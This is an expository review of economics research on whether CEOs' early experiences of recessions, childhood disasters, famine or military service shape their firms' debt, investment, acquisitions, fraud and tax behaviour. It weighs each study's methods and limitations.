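Recessions happen every few years, so they produce many small cohorts instead of a single large one. In *Shaped by Booms and Busts* (2011, final version published in 2017), Schoar and Zuo used this to study whether chief executives who began their careers during a recession run companies differently.

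*Does the Market Value CEO Styles?* (Schoar and Zuo, 2016) counts a chief executive as a "recession CEO" if he or she turned 24 in a recession year, as dated by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The most common age for a first job in the data was 24. Using the actual starting date would have been more accurate but less useful, because people can wait out a recession at business school, and those who do may differ from those who take whatever job they can get. A measure based on birth year avoids this problem because people cannot choose when they are born.

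A chief executive born in 1950 turned 24 in 1974, during a recession. One born in 1954 turned 24 in 1978, when the economy was growing, and one born in 1958 did so in 1982, during another recession. The three are close in age and will run companies in many of the same years. If the first and third run their companies more cautiously than the second, neither ageing nor a gradual change between generations can easily explain it. The design is therefore considerably better than comparing Depression babies with everyone else.

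Schoar and Zuo put some people in the wrong group. For example, someone born in 1958 who left college at 21 and started work in 1979, before the slump, is still counted as having started in a recession. If these mistakes are random, they make the estimated effect too small.

For the 2016 paper, Schoar and Zuo used companies in a database of American executives' pay between 1992 and 2007. They found 2,249 changes of chief executive. Of the incoming executives, 502 (22%) were recession starters, almost four times the number of Depression babies in the study by Malmendier and colleagues.

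Schoar and Zuo found that companies run by recession starters spent less on buildings, machinery and R&D, had lower leverage and overheads, and tied up less money in stock and unpaid customer bills. Their share prices were also less volatile. Their return on assets was similar to that of other companies, so the caution did not seem to reduce accounting profit. The leverage finding differs from the Depression-baby result, where the evidence for caution appeared in the kink and not in leverage. Schoar and Zuo also report that investors welcomed the appointment of recession starters, a finding discussed in the section on whether the company changes because of the person.

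### What the first job might explain

A recession at age 24 can influence a person's career through their first job, without making them fearful. Schoar and Zuo found that people who started work in recessions tended to take their first jobs at smaller or private companies, and that the characteristics of the first job largely accounted for later differences in management style. Those who started in recessions became chief executives sooner than others, but at smaller companies. According to antidismal's *Economic conditions have effect on CEOs* (2012), a blog summary of the paper's first draft, they also earned less and were more likely to stay at one company than to move between companies and industries.

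Suppose two engineering graduates are equally able. One joins a large manufacturer in a boom year and learns how to get a committee to approve a $50 million budget. The other graduates in a recession, when large manufacturers aren't hiring, and joins a family firm with 80 employees, where she learns to delay an order until a customer has paid. Thirty years later she runs a medium-sized company and watches its costs closely. That habit may come from her first job rather than from a fear of recessions. If the family firm had hired her in a boom year, she might run her company in much the same way.

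This would still be an imprint, because the habits outlast the conditions in which she learned them. But the cause would be her first employer, and the recession would matter only by affecting which employer she got. This explanation also fits the evidence on memory and learning better than a lasting fear does. In Malmendier and Nagel's formula with λ = 1, the year in which a 51-year-old was 24 has a weight of only 1.9%, so one bad year that long ago should hardly change anyone's view of the economy. Working habits could last much longer than such beliefs, because people practise them every day, while new information keeps correcting the beliefs.

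Schoar and Zuo suggest another reason the style might last. A manager who starts out in a recession may learn more about cutting costs because it suits their existing reputation for thrift. If companies that want a cost-cutter then hire people with that reputation, the early difference will grow over a career. Schoar and Zuo found no sign of managers trying to shed the style that their starting year predicted.

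However, matching is a problem here too, because companies don't hire recession starters at random. Small companies may borrow and invest less for reasons unrelated to their managers, and researchers can adjust for size but not for everything that goes with it. If recession starters do change employers less often, the problem is harder to solve, because Bertrand and Schoar's method of following managers from one company to another works only for those who move. When someone spends a whole career at one company, it is hard to tell whether the manager made the company thrifty or learned thrift there.

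### Learning from a company in trouble

Some executives experience financial distress as adults, by working at a company that nearly fails. In *Looking in the Rearview Mirror*, Amy Dittmar and Ran Duchin (2016) used employment histories to identify chief executives who had previously worked at such a company. The companies they later ran had less debt, held more cash and invested less than other companies.

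The distress happened at a different company, which matters because a chief executive who cuts debt after a crisis at the company he still runs may simply be responding to its weak finances or to anxious lenders. Those reasons don't apply at a new employer with healthy finances, so the caution more likely came from the executive. However, boards may hire people from troubled companies because they want someone careful. Dittmar and Duchin tried to address this by studying changes of chief executive that did not result from the company's own circumstances.

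Dittmar and Duchin also found that distress had a stronger effect when it was more recent or came at an important point in the executive's career. Malmendier and Nagel similarly found that recent experience counted most among households. Executives can apparently learn to avoid debt in middle age, so a sensitive period early in life isn't necessary for a lasting effect on company policy. These findings do not rule out childhood effects, which Dittmar and Duchin did not study.

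Later experiences make the findings on Depression babies harder to interpret. By 1985, a chief executive born in 1925 had worked through several recessions and may have seen one of his employers come close to failing. Birth year alone doesn't capture those experiences, and Dittmar and Duchin's results suggest they could have mattered more to him than the bank failures of his childhood.

The 2008 financial crisis should allow a new test. Malmendier and colleagues predicted in 2011 that young people who first encountered financial markets during the crisis would bring that experience with them as the next generation of corporate leaders. People who turned 24 in 2008 or 2009 will reach 51, the average age of new chief executives in Schoar and Zuo's sample, around 2035. Researchers will then have far better records of their first jobs and former employers than anyone has for the children of the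 1930s. Those records may make it possible to separate the effect of the crisis itself from the effect of the jobs available during it.

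## Natural disasters and famine in childhood

The Depression affected a whole generation, which makes its effects hard to separate from age and time. A tornado can hit one county and miss another in the same year, so researchers can compare chief executives of the same age who grew up with and without a disaster nearby. Bernile and colleagues used this variation most fully, and later studies of childhood disasters borrow heavily from their method.

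### From a storm record to a type of boss

Bernile and colleagues began with 6,804 chief executives of American companies in the S&P 1500 index and found a reliable date and place of birth for 2,102 of them. They then dropped executives who were born abroad or whose county of birth they could not establish, and companies with missing accounting data. That left 1,508 chief executives and 8,533 firm-years (each is one company observed for one year) between 1992 and 2012.

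They also assembled a list of 657,919 natural disasters by county from 1900 to 2010, including earthquakes, hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and fires. Most did little harm, and the average disaster killed 0.115 people.

For each year between a chief executive's fifth and fifteenth birthdays, the researchers divided disaster deaths in the birth county by its population, then averaged the results. If a tornado killed 5 people in a county of 50,000 and nobody died in a disaster in the other nine years, the death rate would be 10 per 100,000 in the year of the tornado, and the average would be 1 per 100,000 a year. In a county of 5,000, the same five deaths would give an average of 10 per 100,000. Dividing by population is sensible because a child in the smaller county is more likely to have known one of the dead.

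The researchers then sorted the chief executives into three groups. The first (33.2%) had no disaster deaths in their county during those years. The "extreme" group (11.0%, or about 166 people) had the highest death rates, and the "medium" group (55.8%) was everyone in between. The medium group therefore ranges from someone whose county of a million people lost one resident to a flood in ten years to someone whose county's death rate fell just short of the extreme group's. Tim Cook, born in Mobile, Alabama, in 1960, had 1.15 deaths from 57 disasters in his county, and Steve Jobs, born in San Francisco in 1955, had 31.6 deaths from 39 disasters. The death counts are fractional presumably because the records divide a storm's deaths among the counties it crossed.

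It is unclear how severe the disasters in an "extreme" childhood were. Bernile and colleagues set the cutoff at a death rate of about 0.05%. If this is a yearly average, a county of 50,000 at the cutoff would have lost an average of 25 people a year for ten years. But the counties in the study lost fewer than 16 people each, on average, over the ten years, so the published rate may be in a different unit. The ranking of the chief executives would still be right, but those in the extreme group would not necessarily have survived repeated catastrophes.

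### What their companies did

The table compares companies whose chief executives had medium or extreme exposure with companies whose chief executives had none. The differences are in percentage points and are adjusted for the company, the calendar year, the executive's birthplace and birth year, and company features such as size and profitability.

| Outcome | Medium exposure | Extreme exposure | Sample average |
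|---|---|---|---|
| Debt as a share of assets | +3.3 | −3.5 | 25.4% |
| Cash as a share of assets | −1.2 | +2.2 | 11% |
| Chance of announcing an acquisition in a year | +6.1 | −8.1 | 30% or 42% |
| Share-price volatility over a year | +3.7 | −3.6 | 38.6% |
| Chance of filing for bankruptcy in the next year | +0.9 | −1.5 | about 1% |

Bernile and colleagues give two different averages for acquisitions in separate parts of the paper, but the direction of the results is the same whichever is right.

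A company with $1 billion of assets might have $254 million of debt under a CEO with no childhood exposure to disasters. The estimates imply that the same company would have $287 million of debt under a CEO with medium exposure and $219 million under one with extreme exposure. These differences are large and, unlike the Depression-baby result, appear in leverage itself.

They don't appear in the raw averages, however. Leverage was about 26% at companies run by the unexposed and medium groups, and 24% at those run by the extreme group. The 3.3-point gap emerges only after the adjustments, which include comparing each company with itself under different bosses, so the adjustments deserve a close look. But the gap does not depend on that comparison alone. When the researchers averaged each chief executive's years at a company into one observation and compared companies within an industry instead,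 they estimated gaps of +3.0 points for the medium group and −3.4 points for the extreme group.

A new CEO inherits the previous CEO's debt, so leverage is slow to reflect the new CEO's preferences. The researchers therefore looked at how companies funded spending that exceeded what the business brought in. On average, companies borrowed 69 cents of each dollar they needed. Companies whose CEOs had extreme exposure to disasters borrowed about 16 cents less per dollar than those with unexposed CEOs. Companies whose CEOs had medium exposure borrowed about 5 cents more, though the evidence for this increase is weak.

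Lenders seem to have noticed the difference. On a scale of 27 credit ratings, companies run by the medium group were rated about half a step below those with unexposed chief executives, and companies run by the extreme group were rated a little over half a step above. Banks charged the medium group 0.17 percentage points more on new loans, or $170,000 a year on a loan of $100 million, even after adjusting for leverage, rating and collateral. The extreme group's discount on bank loans was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustments.

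The bankruptcy estimates deserve less weight. They show a 1% risk falling by 1.5 percentage points, which is impossible. They come from a linear probability model, which can produce impossible values when events are rare. The published averages also imply only about one bankruptcy filing in the extreme group's 833 firm-years, so a second filing would have changed the results considerably.

Share-price reactions to acquisitions give some idea of whether shareholders gained. Bosses with medium exposure were 7.9 percentage points more likely than unexposed bosses to buy a company in an unrelated industry, and 7.4 points less likely to pay entirely in shares, which would have passed some of the risk to the seller. In the five trading days around the announcement, shares of the medium group's companies did 0.57 percentage points worse than those of companies with unexposed bosses, while shares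 of the extreme group's companies did 1.25 points better. For a buyer worth $10 billion, those differences equal $57 million and $125 million. Investors apparently thought the medium group's deals too risky, although the 0.57-point gap is only weakly significant and the market's five-day reaction can be wrong.

### Neighbours, random birthplaces and successors

Some places may produce bold people for reasons unrelated to disasters, such as their schools, local industries or the kind of parents who settle there. Bernile and colleagues tested this by comparing chief executives whose home county had a major disaster with others who were the same age at the time and lived in unaffected counties within 100 miles. Companies run by executives from the affected counties had 5.4 points less debt relative to assets and 2.7 points more cash, and were 10.7 points less likely to announce an acquisition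 in a given year.

This comparison is probably the paper's best evidence that severe disasters matter, because neighbouring counties tend to share an economy and a climate. It does not support the claim about mild disasters, which is the more surprising half of the theory. Many of the neighbours presumably had some disaster deaths in their own county, which would put them in the medium group. If mild exposure makes people bolder, the comparison exaggerates how cautious severe disasters made the others.

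In another test, the researchers gave each chief executive a random birth county from the sample, recalculated disaster exposure, and repeated this 500 times. Only 0.4% to 1.6% of the repetitions produced a significant effect in the same direction and at least as large as the real one, so the statistical method alone does not explain the pattern. But random birthplaces also break any link with local schools or family wealth, so this test cannot separate the effect of disasters from that of other features of the real birthplaces.

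The researchers also looked at changes of chief executive whose timing the board did not choose. Of 678 changes, 85 met this condition and had enough data, and 41 of those were between chief executives from different exposure groups. The ratio of debt to assets, measured relative to the industry, rose by 1.0 point in the 20 companies whose new chief executive was expected to be bolder and fell by 1.1 points in the 21 whose new one was expected to be more cautious. A gap that large would arise by chance about 8 times in 100. The 4.5-point gap in volatility was clearer, while the difference in cash was not significant. With only 41 companies, the test provides some support but is not conclusive.

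### Birthplaces, missing executives and cut-offs

Some families will have moved away from the birth county, so the researchers checked whether the results held for people who had probably stayed. For part of the sample, they knew where the person had obtained a Social Security number, usually at about 15, and three-quarters of these people had obtained it in their state of birth. They report that all the results became stronger when they kept only this three-quarters, but the published estimates are more mixed. The medium group's extra debt rose from 3.3 to 4.1 points, while the extreme group's reduction in debt shrank from 3.5 to 2.9 points and the medium group's extra acquisitions halved. If movers had merely been diluting a real effect, removing them should have strengthened the results for both groups.

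The data on older chief executives' childhoods are a more serious problem. The study's national database starts in 1960. For earlier years the researchers relied on government archives, web searches and, for fires, Wikipedia lists, which tend to record the worst events. The average hurricane entry for a county shows 15 deaths before 1960 and 0.12 afterwards. Anyone born before 1945 had turned 15 by the end of 1959, so the data on their childhoods come entirely from the patchier records. Bernile and colleagues repeated the analysis without younger chief executives and found the following results for leverage.

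| Chief executives included | Medium exposure | Extreme exposure | Firm-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +3.3 | −3.5 | 8,533 |
| Born before 1955 | +2.7 | −4.0 | 7,607 |
| Born before 1950 | +1.6 | −4.4 | 6,490 |
| Born before 1945 | −0.2 | −7.7 | 4,774 |

The extra debt at companies run by executives with medium exposure shrinks at each step and disappears among those born before 1945, who make up more than half the sample. Poor records could explain this, because executives whose counties had a few small, unrecorded floods would be counted as unexposed, making the two groups look alike. Alternatively, mild disasters may never have affected borrowing, and something else about younger executives may have produced the gap. Among executives born before 1945, those with medium exposure did run companies that held less cash, made more acquisitions and had more volatile shares, so there is still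 some evidence that mild exposure matters. But the evidence that it raises debt is much weaker than the headline estimate suggests.

The sample also leans towards well-known people. The researchers found usable birth details for under a third of the chief executives, and the remaining companies were on average more than six times as large as the typical listed American company. Bernile and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to the executives they could not trace, but see no obvious reason why the differences they found within the sample should be wrong. One possible reason is that biographers write about bosses whose gambles paid off. If mild disasters make people bolder, the sample may include bold executives who succeeded and miss many who failed early.

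The researchers chose the cut-off for the extreme group, but moving it did not change the pattern. The extreme group's leverage was 2.5 points below the unexposed group's when the cut-off was the top 15%, 3.5 points below at the top 10%, and 4.9 points below at the top 5%, so the gap widened with deadlier exposure.

They also dropped the groups and fitted a curve to the death rate, which I will call x here only as a label for the formula:

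change in leverage = 0.058x − 0.061x²

Leverage rises with the death rate to a peak at 0.058 ÷ (2 × 0.061), or 0.48 on the scale used, and then falls. At about twice that death rate, leverage is back at the unexposed level, and beyond that it is lower. By the same calculation, the turning point is 0.45 for cash, 0.43 for acquisitions and 0.49 for volatility. All four are close to the original cut-off for the extreme group, which is reassuring, although a curve of this form can only bend once and so could not have shown a more complicated pattern.

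Even if the effect of exposure is real, it may come from economic loss rather than from seeing people die. Disasters that killed many people also destroyed homes and crops, and the correlation between deaths and economic damage in the sample was 0.83, too high to separate their effects. A child whose father lost his farm in a flood might grow up careful with money even if the flood itself did not frighten the child.

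### Do other studies find the same reversal?

Later researchers have mostly asked whether an executive lived through a disaster at all. They define disasters so differently that "exposed" means something different in each study.

| Study | What counts as exposure between ages 5 and 15 | Share of chief executives exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Bernile and colleagues | Any disaster death in the county | 66.8% |
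| O'Sullivan and colleagues | A disaster or accident that killed at least 10 people | 15.2% |

O'Sullivan and colleagues followed 286 large companies from 1995 to 2010. Of the companies' 453 chief executives, 69 had been exposed in childhood to natural disasters, which killed 41 people on average. The researchers measured each company's social performance with ratings in six areas, such as the environment and the treatment of employees. A company with 2 of 5 possible strengths and 1 of 4 possible concerns in one area has a net score there of 0.40 minus 0.25, or 0.15. The company's overall score is the sum of its net scores in the six areas.

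Within the same company, the total was 0.287 higher under exposed chief executives than under others. This difference is fairly large, since the middle half of companies fell within a range of 0.80. It came from fewer concerns, with no detectable change in strengths, so exposed chief executives were apparently better at keeping their companies out of trouble but no more inclined to do good works.

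The benefit was larger among those exposed between ages 5 and 10 than among those exposed later, as a sensitive period would predict, and it increased with the number of deaths without reversing. However, both comparisons involve at most 69 people, and they compare different companies instead of the same company under different bosses. The results also do not really contradict the reversal in risk-taking. An event with 10 or more deaths is likely to be at the severe end of what American children experience, where Bernile and colleagues found caution, and avoiding lawsuits and scandals is a form of caution too.

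The disagreement is sharper over debt. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Early Trauma Shapes CEO Risk Appetite*, studied whether companies borrow from banks or sell bonds. Banks watch borrowers closely and may impose conditions, while thousands of bondholders find it harder to act together. The researchers expected disaster survivors to be bolder and to dislike supervision, and so to prefer bonds.

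The study covered 574 companies between 2002 and 2017. Of their 687 chief executives, 80 (11.6%) had lived through at least one significant disaster. On average, bank loans made up 35.3% of a company's debt and bonds made up 54.4%. Under chief executives who had lived through a disaster, the share of bank loans was 6.8 percentage points lower and the share of bonds was 7.4 points higher.

Li and colleagues interpret this as a taste for risk and independence. But their exposed group is about as small as the extreme group of Bernile and colleagues, and most of the people they treat as unexposed probably had some disaster deaths in their county. If the two groups overlap much, the people Li and colleagues call bold are those Bernile and colleagues found cautious. The finding on bonds could also fit caution, because companies with good credit ratings can sell bonds more easily, and companies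 run by bosses with extreme exposure had better ratings. Li and colleagues adjust for whether a company has a rating and whether it is investment grade, which should remove part of this explanation, but ratings can still differ within those broad categories.

Li and colleagues tested for a reversal by splitting chief executives into mild, moderate and severe exposure, based on the number of deaths. Compared with the moderate group, which lay between the 90th and 95th percentiles, the severe group showed the strongest shift towards bonds, 9.8 points, and the mild group showed no significant shift. If the percentiles cover the whole sample, most of the mild group had lived through no disaster. Because chief executives with no exposure were not a separate group, the test could not have found the pattern reported in 2017.

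The main result also disappeared when the researchers compared each company with itself over time. They suggest, plausibly, that too few companies switched between exposed and unexposed chief executives for the test to work, since only 23 of the changes they studied involved such a switch. But companies that already preferred bonds may also have been more likely to hire exposed executives. An analysis of the 23 changes supported the researchers' view, but some of these were forced departures, and boards choose when to force an executive out.

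Evidence on share prices seems to support the view that childhood disasters make executives bolder. Chen and colleagues (2021) found that companies run by people who had lived through a disaster in childhood had a higher risk of a share price crash. Such crashes can happen when managers hold back bad news until they can no longer hide it. Choi and Jung (2021), however, linked early trauma to more transparent financial reporting. Both findings could be right if war and storms affect people differently, or if one study covered more severe experiences than the other, but researchers would need to measure severity the same way in both studies to find out.

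### The Great Chinese Famine

The famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people in China, far more than any disaster in the American records. If the theory of Bernile and colleagues applies to famine as well as storms, the survivors should have become cautious.

Some findings are consistent with greater caution. Yao and colleagues (2020) associated early trauma of this kind with better-quality financial reporting. Researchers in 2024 linked chief executives' experience of the famine, and of military service, to fewer patents at their companies. Those executives may have avoided uncertain research. But hunger can also damage a child's health and interrupt schooling, and a less educated executive's company might file fewer patents even if the executive is no more averse to risk. A tornado that spares the family home is a cleaner test because it is less likely to affect health or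 schooling.

Studies of the famine face the same problem as studies of Depression babies, because everyone in China of a certain age lived through it. Researchers can address this by comparing provinces, since some suffered far more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies whose bosses come from a hard-hit province have leverage of 40% if the boss was a child during the famine and 46% if he was born afterwards. In a province that suffered little, the figures are 43% and 47%. Companies with older bosses borrow less in both places, by 6 points in the hard-hit province and 4 points in the other. The 4 points may reflect age, or other upheavals the whole generation shared, so only the remaining 2 points can plausibly come from the famine's severity.

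Even this comparison includes only survivors. In the worst-hit provinces, children who lived may have been unusually strong or had parents with access to food, and either could affect how they later ran a company. This is hardly a problem in the American studies, since almost every child in a county hit by a tornado survives.

The 2024 study uses mandatory changes of chief executive, which are less likely to happen because a company wants a different attitude to research. If the rule is a retirement age, however, the successor will usually be younger, so companies will tend to move from a chief executive who remembers the famine to one who does not, and rarely the other way. Chinese companies were filing many more patents over these decades anyway, so the comparison with companies that kept their chief executive matters a great deal.

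## Military service

Unlike people who experience natural disasters, many soldiers choose to serve, so veterans may have differed from other executives before they enlisted. Two research teams used wartime drafts to address this problem and reached opposite conclusions about how military service relates to debt at American companies.

Earlier research suggested that military service could make executives either more or less willing to take risks. Psychologists have found that soldiers who saw combat take more risks after returning home, so veterans might borrow more. But armed forces also teach obedience and duty, which might make veterans more careful. *Military CEOs* (Benmelech and Frydman, 2014) cites a comparison in which 23% of cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, agreed that it is hard to get ahead without cutting corners, compared with 53% of civilian students. This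 difference may have existed before the cadets enrolled.

### More debt under World War II veterans

Malmendier and colleagues looked up the service records of chief executives at the large companies they had used to study the Depression. They found biographies for 285 executives, 64 of whom had served. They compared each company's market leverage under a veteran with its leverage under earlier or later chief executives, adjusting for the calendar year.

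Leverage was 3.5 percentage points higher under executives who had served in the military, 13% above the average of about 27%. For a company whose debt and shares are together worth $10 billion, that is roughly $350 million of extra debt. The evidence is weak, since a gap at least this large would appear about 9 times in 100 even if service had no effect.

World War II veterans accounted for almost all of the gap. Leverage under them was about 7 percentage points higher, or 25% above the average, while leverage under other veterans was almost the same as under people who had never served. The researchers think bolder men volunteering is unlikely to explain the result, because the wartime draft took so many men. They also think World War II veterans were more likely to have seen combat. However, only 12 of the chief executives had served in the Korean War and 8 in Vietnam, too few to show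 that those wars had no effect.

Some other evidence also suggests that veterans take more risks as chief executives. The business press called them "cautious" or "conservative" less often than other chief executives, and they were more likely to buy other companies. But Malmendier and colleagues found no relation between military service and the kink, their tax-based measure of caution about debt. Depression babies showed the reverse pattern, with an effect on the kink but none on leverage. If both experiences had changed attitudes toward debt, one would expect each to affect both measures.

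Depression babies and veterans overlap. A man born in 1923 counts as a Depression baby, and he turned 18 in 1941, the year the United States entered World War II. On this account, his childhood made him avoid debt and his military service made him seek it. Both effects could be real, but to separate them researchers need to compare veterans with men of the same age who did not serve. Those men were not a random group, because until the Korean War the main grounds for deferment were disability and work in war production or farming.

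### Less investment under veterans in general

Benmelech and Frydman studied a much larger sample of 4,013 chief executives at 2,402 companies between 1980 and 2006. About 1,100 of them had served, usually for less than four years, and most of those whose rank is known had been junior officers. The researchers compared companies in the same industry and year, and adjusted for the executive's age, birthplace and education as well as the company's size and finances.

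The raw averages broadly resemble the findings of Malmendier and colleagues. Companies run by veterans had market leverage of 29.9%, against 25.3% elsewhere, and slightly higher capital spending. After the adjustments, the differences reversed. Companies run by veterans spent less on capital investment and on R&D, by 0.5% of assets each, and their market leverage was 1.6 points lower. The R&D gap is about a tenth of the average R&D budget. The adjustments matter a great deal because veterans seem to have run more companies in industries that borrow and build a lot, and more of them were in charge in the 1980s than later.

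Benmelech and Frydman tested eight outcomes and found an effect on four, and they caution that some effects will appear by chance when researchers test so many. The leverage result is the most fragile because it was no longer statistically significant when they left out people who had served for more than six years.

They also found that the lower spending came from people who had served four years or less. Those who served longer spent about as much as people who had never served, and perhaps more on R&D. This fits poorly with the idea that the armed forces teach caution, because longer service should then have had a larger effect. It would make sense if most of the lesson came in the first months of training, or if brief service reflected something else, such as having been the right age for a draft.

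### How a draft separates service from temperament

If careful men were more likely to join the army, veterans' companies would spend less even if military service did not change the men. To rule this out, Benmelech and Frydman used executives' year of birth, which affected their chance of serving because the demand for soldiers rose and fell with each war.

One study compared chief executives from two neighbouring birth cohorts. Men born between 1931 and 1936 were of draft age during or just after the Korean War. Men born between 1937 and 1942 turned 18 between 1955 and 1960, when the armed forces needed fewer recruits. Among the chief executives in the sample, the older group was about 18 percentage points more likely to have served.

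The researchers then compared the companies run by the two groups, regardless of who had served. Both groups include careful and bold men, so this comparison removes self-selection into military service. The published estimates imply that companies run by the older group spent less on capital projects each year, by about 0.69% of assets.

Finally, they attributed that whole gap to the additional veterans. If 18 extra veterans in every 100 chief executives lowered the average by 0.69 points, each of them must have lowered spending at his own company by 0.69 ÷ 0.18, or 3.8 points. Economists call this method instrumental variables. The table compares its results with those of the ordinary comparison, in percentage points.

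| Outcome | Ordinary comparison | Korean War draft |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending as a share of assets | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| R&D as a share of assets | −0.5 | −4.6 |
| Book leverage | −1.4 | +5.1 (not significant) |
| Market leverage | −1.6 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| Chance that an alleged fraud begins in a year | −0.7 | −0.3 (not significant) |

The results for capital spending and R&D keep their direction, so a careful temperament among volunteers probably does not explain them. The leverage estimates turn positive but are too imprecise to be much evidence either way. Benmelech and Frydman also tried two other methods based on birth year, and neither produced a significant effect on leverage. Their claim that veterans borrow less is therefore supported only by the ordinary comparison.

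The draft-based estimates for spending are suspiciously large. Companies run by executives who had not served spent an average of 5.3% of assets on R&D, so a cut of 4.6 points would leave only 0.7%. The method also divides by 0.18, which multiplies any error by more than five. If something else about the older group lowered R&D by only 0.3 points, the estimated cut would grow by 1.7 points.

The Depression might also explain part of the difference between the two groups. Men born between 1931 and 1936 spent their early childhoods in it, and the younger group mostly did not. If childhood hardship makes executives cautious, as Malmendier and colleagues argue, the method would wrongly attribute some of that caution to military service. Benmelech and Frydman acknowledge that other events may have shaped the two groups differently, and they call their results based on the draft suggestive.

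A draft lottery would allow a much cleaner test, because it gives men born in the same year different chances of serving. The United States held such lotteries during the Vietnam War, but only two of the sample's 193 chief executives born between 1950 and 1953 had served.

Draft-based estimates also complicate the finding that veterans cope well in a crisis. Benmelech and Frydman measured each company's market value relative to the book value of its assets, a ratio that averages about 1.5. When an industry's profits were unusually low, the ratio fell by 0.09 at companies run by people who had not served and by about 70% less at companies run by veterans. In the draft-based estimates, veterans' companies again lost less value in downturns, but their ratio was 0.57 below that of other companies in ordinary years and still 0.24 below it in downturns. Veterans may therefore limit losses in a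 downturn without making their companies worth more than others.

### Who hires veterans

A draft affects who serves but not which boards hire veterans, so the matching problem remains.

Firm fixed effects would help control for lasting differences between companies, but Benmelech and Frydman did not use them because too few companies in their data switched between veteran and non-veteran CEOs. They say they cannot rule out that veterans sorted into more conservative companies, and they describe their findings as "an association (but not necessarily a causal relation)".

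They looked for signs that cautious companies preferred veterans. If they did, companies that invested less than their industry should have been more likely to appoint one. Across 697 appointments, these companies were no more likely to do so. Companies that had spent more than their industry on R&D over the previous five years were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose a veteran.

This makes the simplest version of the objection less plausible, but it fits another version well. As Benmelech and Frydman suggest, a board that thinks the company has been spending too freely may hire a veteran to cut spending. The veteran's style would then matter, but the board would have wanted the cuts anyway. Benmelech and Frydman report no such test for debt, the outcome on which the two studies' findings differ.

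### Why the studies disagree about debt

| | Malmendier and colleagues | Benmelech and Frydman |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 285, including 64 veterans | 4,013, including about 1,100 veterans |
| Period | 1980–1994 | 1980–2006 |
| Comparison | Successive bosses of the same company | Bosses in the same industry and year |
| Market leverage under veterans | +3.5 points | −1.6 points |
| True effects that would fit the data | −0.6 to +7.6 points | −3.1 to −0.1 points |

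The last row gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published estimates. The two intervals overlap slightly, so a true effect just below zero would be compatible with both studies. The studies do disagree, but by less than the summaries "veterans borrow more" and "veterans borrow less" suggest.

Comparing bosses within a company and comparing them across an industry could also give opposite results from the same data. For example, a company might have leverage of 20% under a boss who never served and 23% under a veteran, while another company in the same industry has leverage of 30% and has never had a veteran boss. Within the first company, leverage is 3 points higher under the veteran. Across the industry, the veteran's 23% is 2 points below the 25% average of the other two bosses. Both studies are right if veterans tend to join companies with little debt and then raise it.

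Comparing the same company under different chief executives is the better design in principle, but it needs enough successions. Malmendier and colleagues had 285 chief executives at about 210 companies, so there were only around 75 successions. If companies had picked veterans at random, perhaps 25 of those would have been between a veteran and a non-veteran. With so few, the estimate could change a lot if two or three companies had borrowed heavily for unrelated reasons.

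Running the comparison within companies on the larger data set could probably show whether the design explains the conflict. The data set covers 4,013 chief executives at 2,402 companies, which implies about 1,600 successions. Benmelech and Frydman report that a veteran replaced someone who had not served in 9.3% of successions, which would be about 150 cases, before counting changes in the other direction. They reasonably worried that such changes were too rare to rely on, but they seem to have had several times as many as Malmendier and colleagues did.

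The most convincing explanation is that the studies largely cover different veterans. Malmendier and colleagues found extra debt only among World War II veterans. When they extended their data to 2007, veterans of Korea and Vietnam again showed no such link. The average veteran in Benmelech and Frydman's sample was born in 1931 and turned 18 four years after World War II ended. If World War II veterans borrowed heavily and later veterans did not, a sample with many later veterans would show little or no extra debt. Researchers could check this by grouping the veterans in the larger sample by war, since the biographies often give the years of service.

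It is unclear from existing data whether combat matters. Malmendier and colleagues suggest that battle makes people bold, while peacetime service could mostly teach people to follow rules. This would explain why they found that veterans ran companies more aggressively, while Benmelech and Frydman found that veterans ran them more conservatively. But neither team knew which executives had fought. Benmelech and Frydman used the 69 former Marines in their sample as a rough proxy for combat veterans and found that their companies performed no differently from those of other veterans, in good times or bad. The proxy is poor because many Marines never see combat and many soldiers do. Researchers would need individual personnel records to test whether combat matters.

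Malmendier and colleagues also suggest that winning a war may matter more than fighting in it. World War II veterans could see their own setbacks as part of a great victory, so they might have learned that bold action succeeds. This is hard to test with a single clear victory, because everyone who took part belongs to the same generation.

The share of chief executives at large American companies who had served in the military fell from 59% in 1980 to 6.2% in 2006, so newer data will add little evidence on the effects of World War II service.

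### Fraud, option dates and taxes

The evidence on rule-following is more consistent than the evidence on debt. Benmelech and Frydman matched their data to 132 cases between 1994 and 2004 in which shareholders sued a company for alleged fraud. In any given year, a fraud was about 0.7 percentage points less likely to begin under a veteran, a 70% reduction from the average. Having a business degree made no difference.

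The reduction is large, but it is based on few events. The published averages imply that only about five of the frauds began under veterans, compared with about 18 expected at the rate for other chief executives. If three more frauds under veterans had gone unnoticed, counting them would shrink the raw gap from roughly 70% to 55%. Lawsuits also capture only the misconduct that shareholders discover and think worth suing over.

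Koch‐Bayram and Wernicke (2018), in *Drilled to obey*, reached the same conclusion using two different measures. They studied 1,265 chief executives, according to *Why Atypical CEOs Have An Edge*, an article from the business school HEC Paris. One measure was whether the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken action against the company over its accounts, which it does in serious cases of deliberate fraud. The other was whether executives had received share options on suspiciously lucky dates.

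An option lets its owner buy shares later at a fixed price, normally the share price on the day the company grants it. If a share costs $25 today but cost $20 on its worst day this month, a company that pretends it granted options on 100,000 shares on that day gives the executive an immediate gain of $500,000. Veterans were less likely to be involved in either kind of misconduct. The option measure is useful because it does not depend on the company having been caught, though some grants fall on low-price days by chance.

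Tax avoidance is usually legal, so researchers can use it to test whether veterans' caution extends beyond obeying the law. Law and Mills (2017), in *Military experience and corporate tax avoidance*, found that companies run by veterans paid an estimated $1 million to $2 million more in tax each year. Their 2014 draft, *Managerial Characteristics and Corporate Taxes*, covers S&P 1500 companies from 1992 to 2011. It found that companies run by veterans paid a 1% to 2% higher share of their profit in tax, used fewer tax havens, and set aside 50% to 60% less to cover tax savings that the authorities might later disallow.

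Law and Mills used a statistical method that estimates separate effects for managers and companies. About half of the variation in tax rates came from differences between managers, and military service was the only personal characteristic that helped to explain it. This is stronger evidence than a comparison across an industry, but Law and Mills say their design cannot show whether managers affect tax rates or are matched with companies that suit them.

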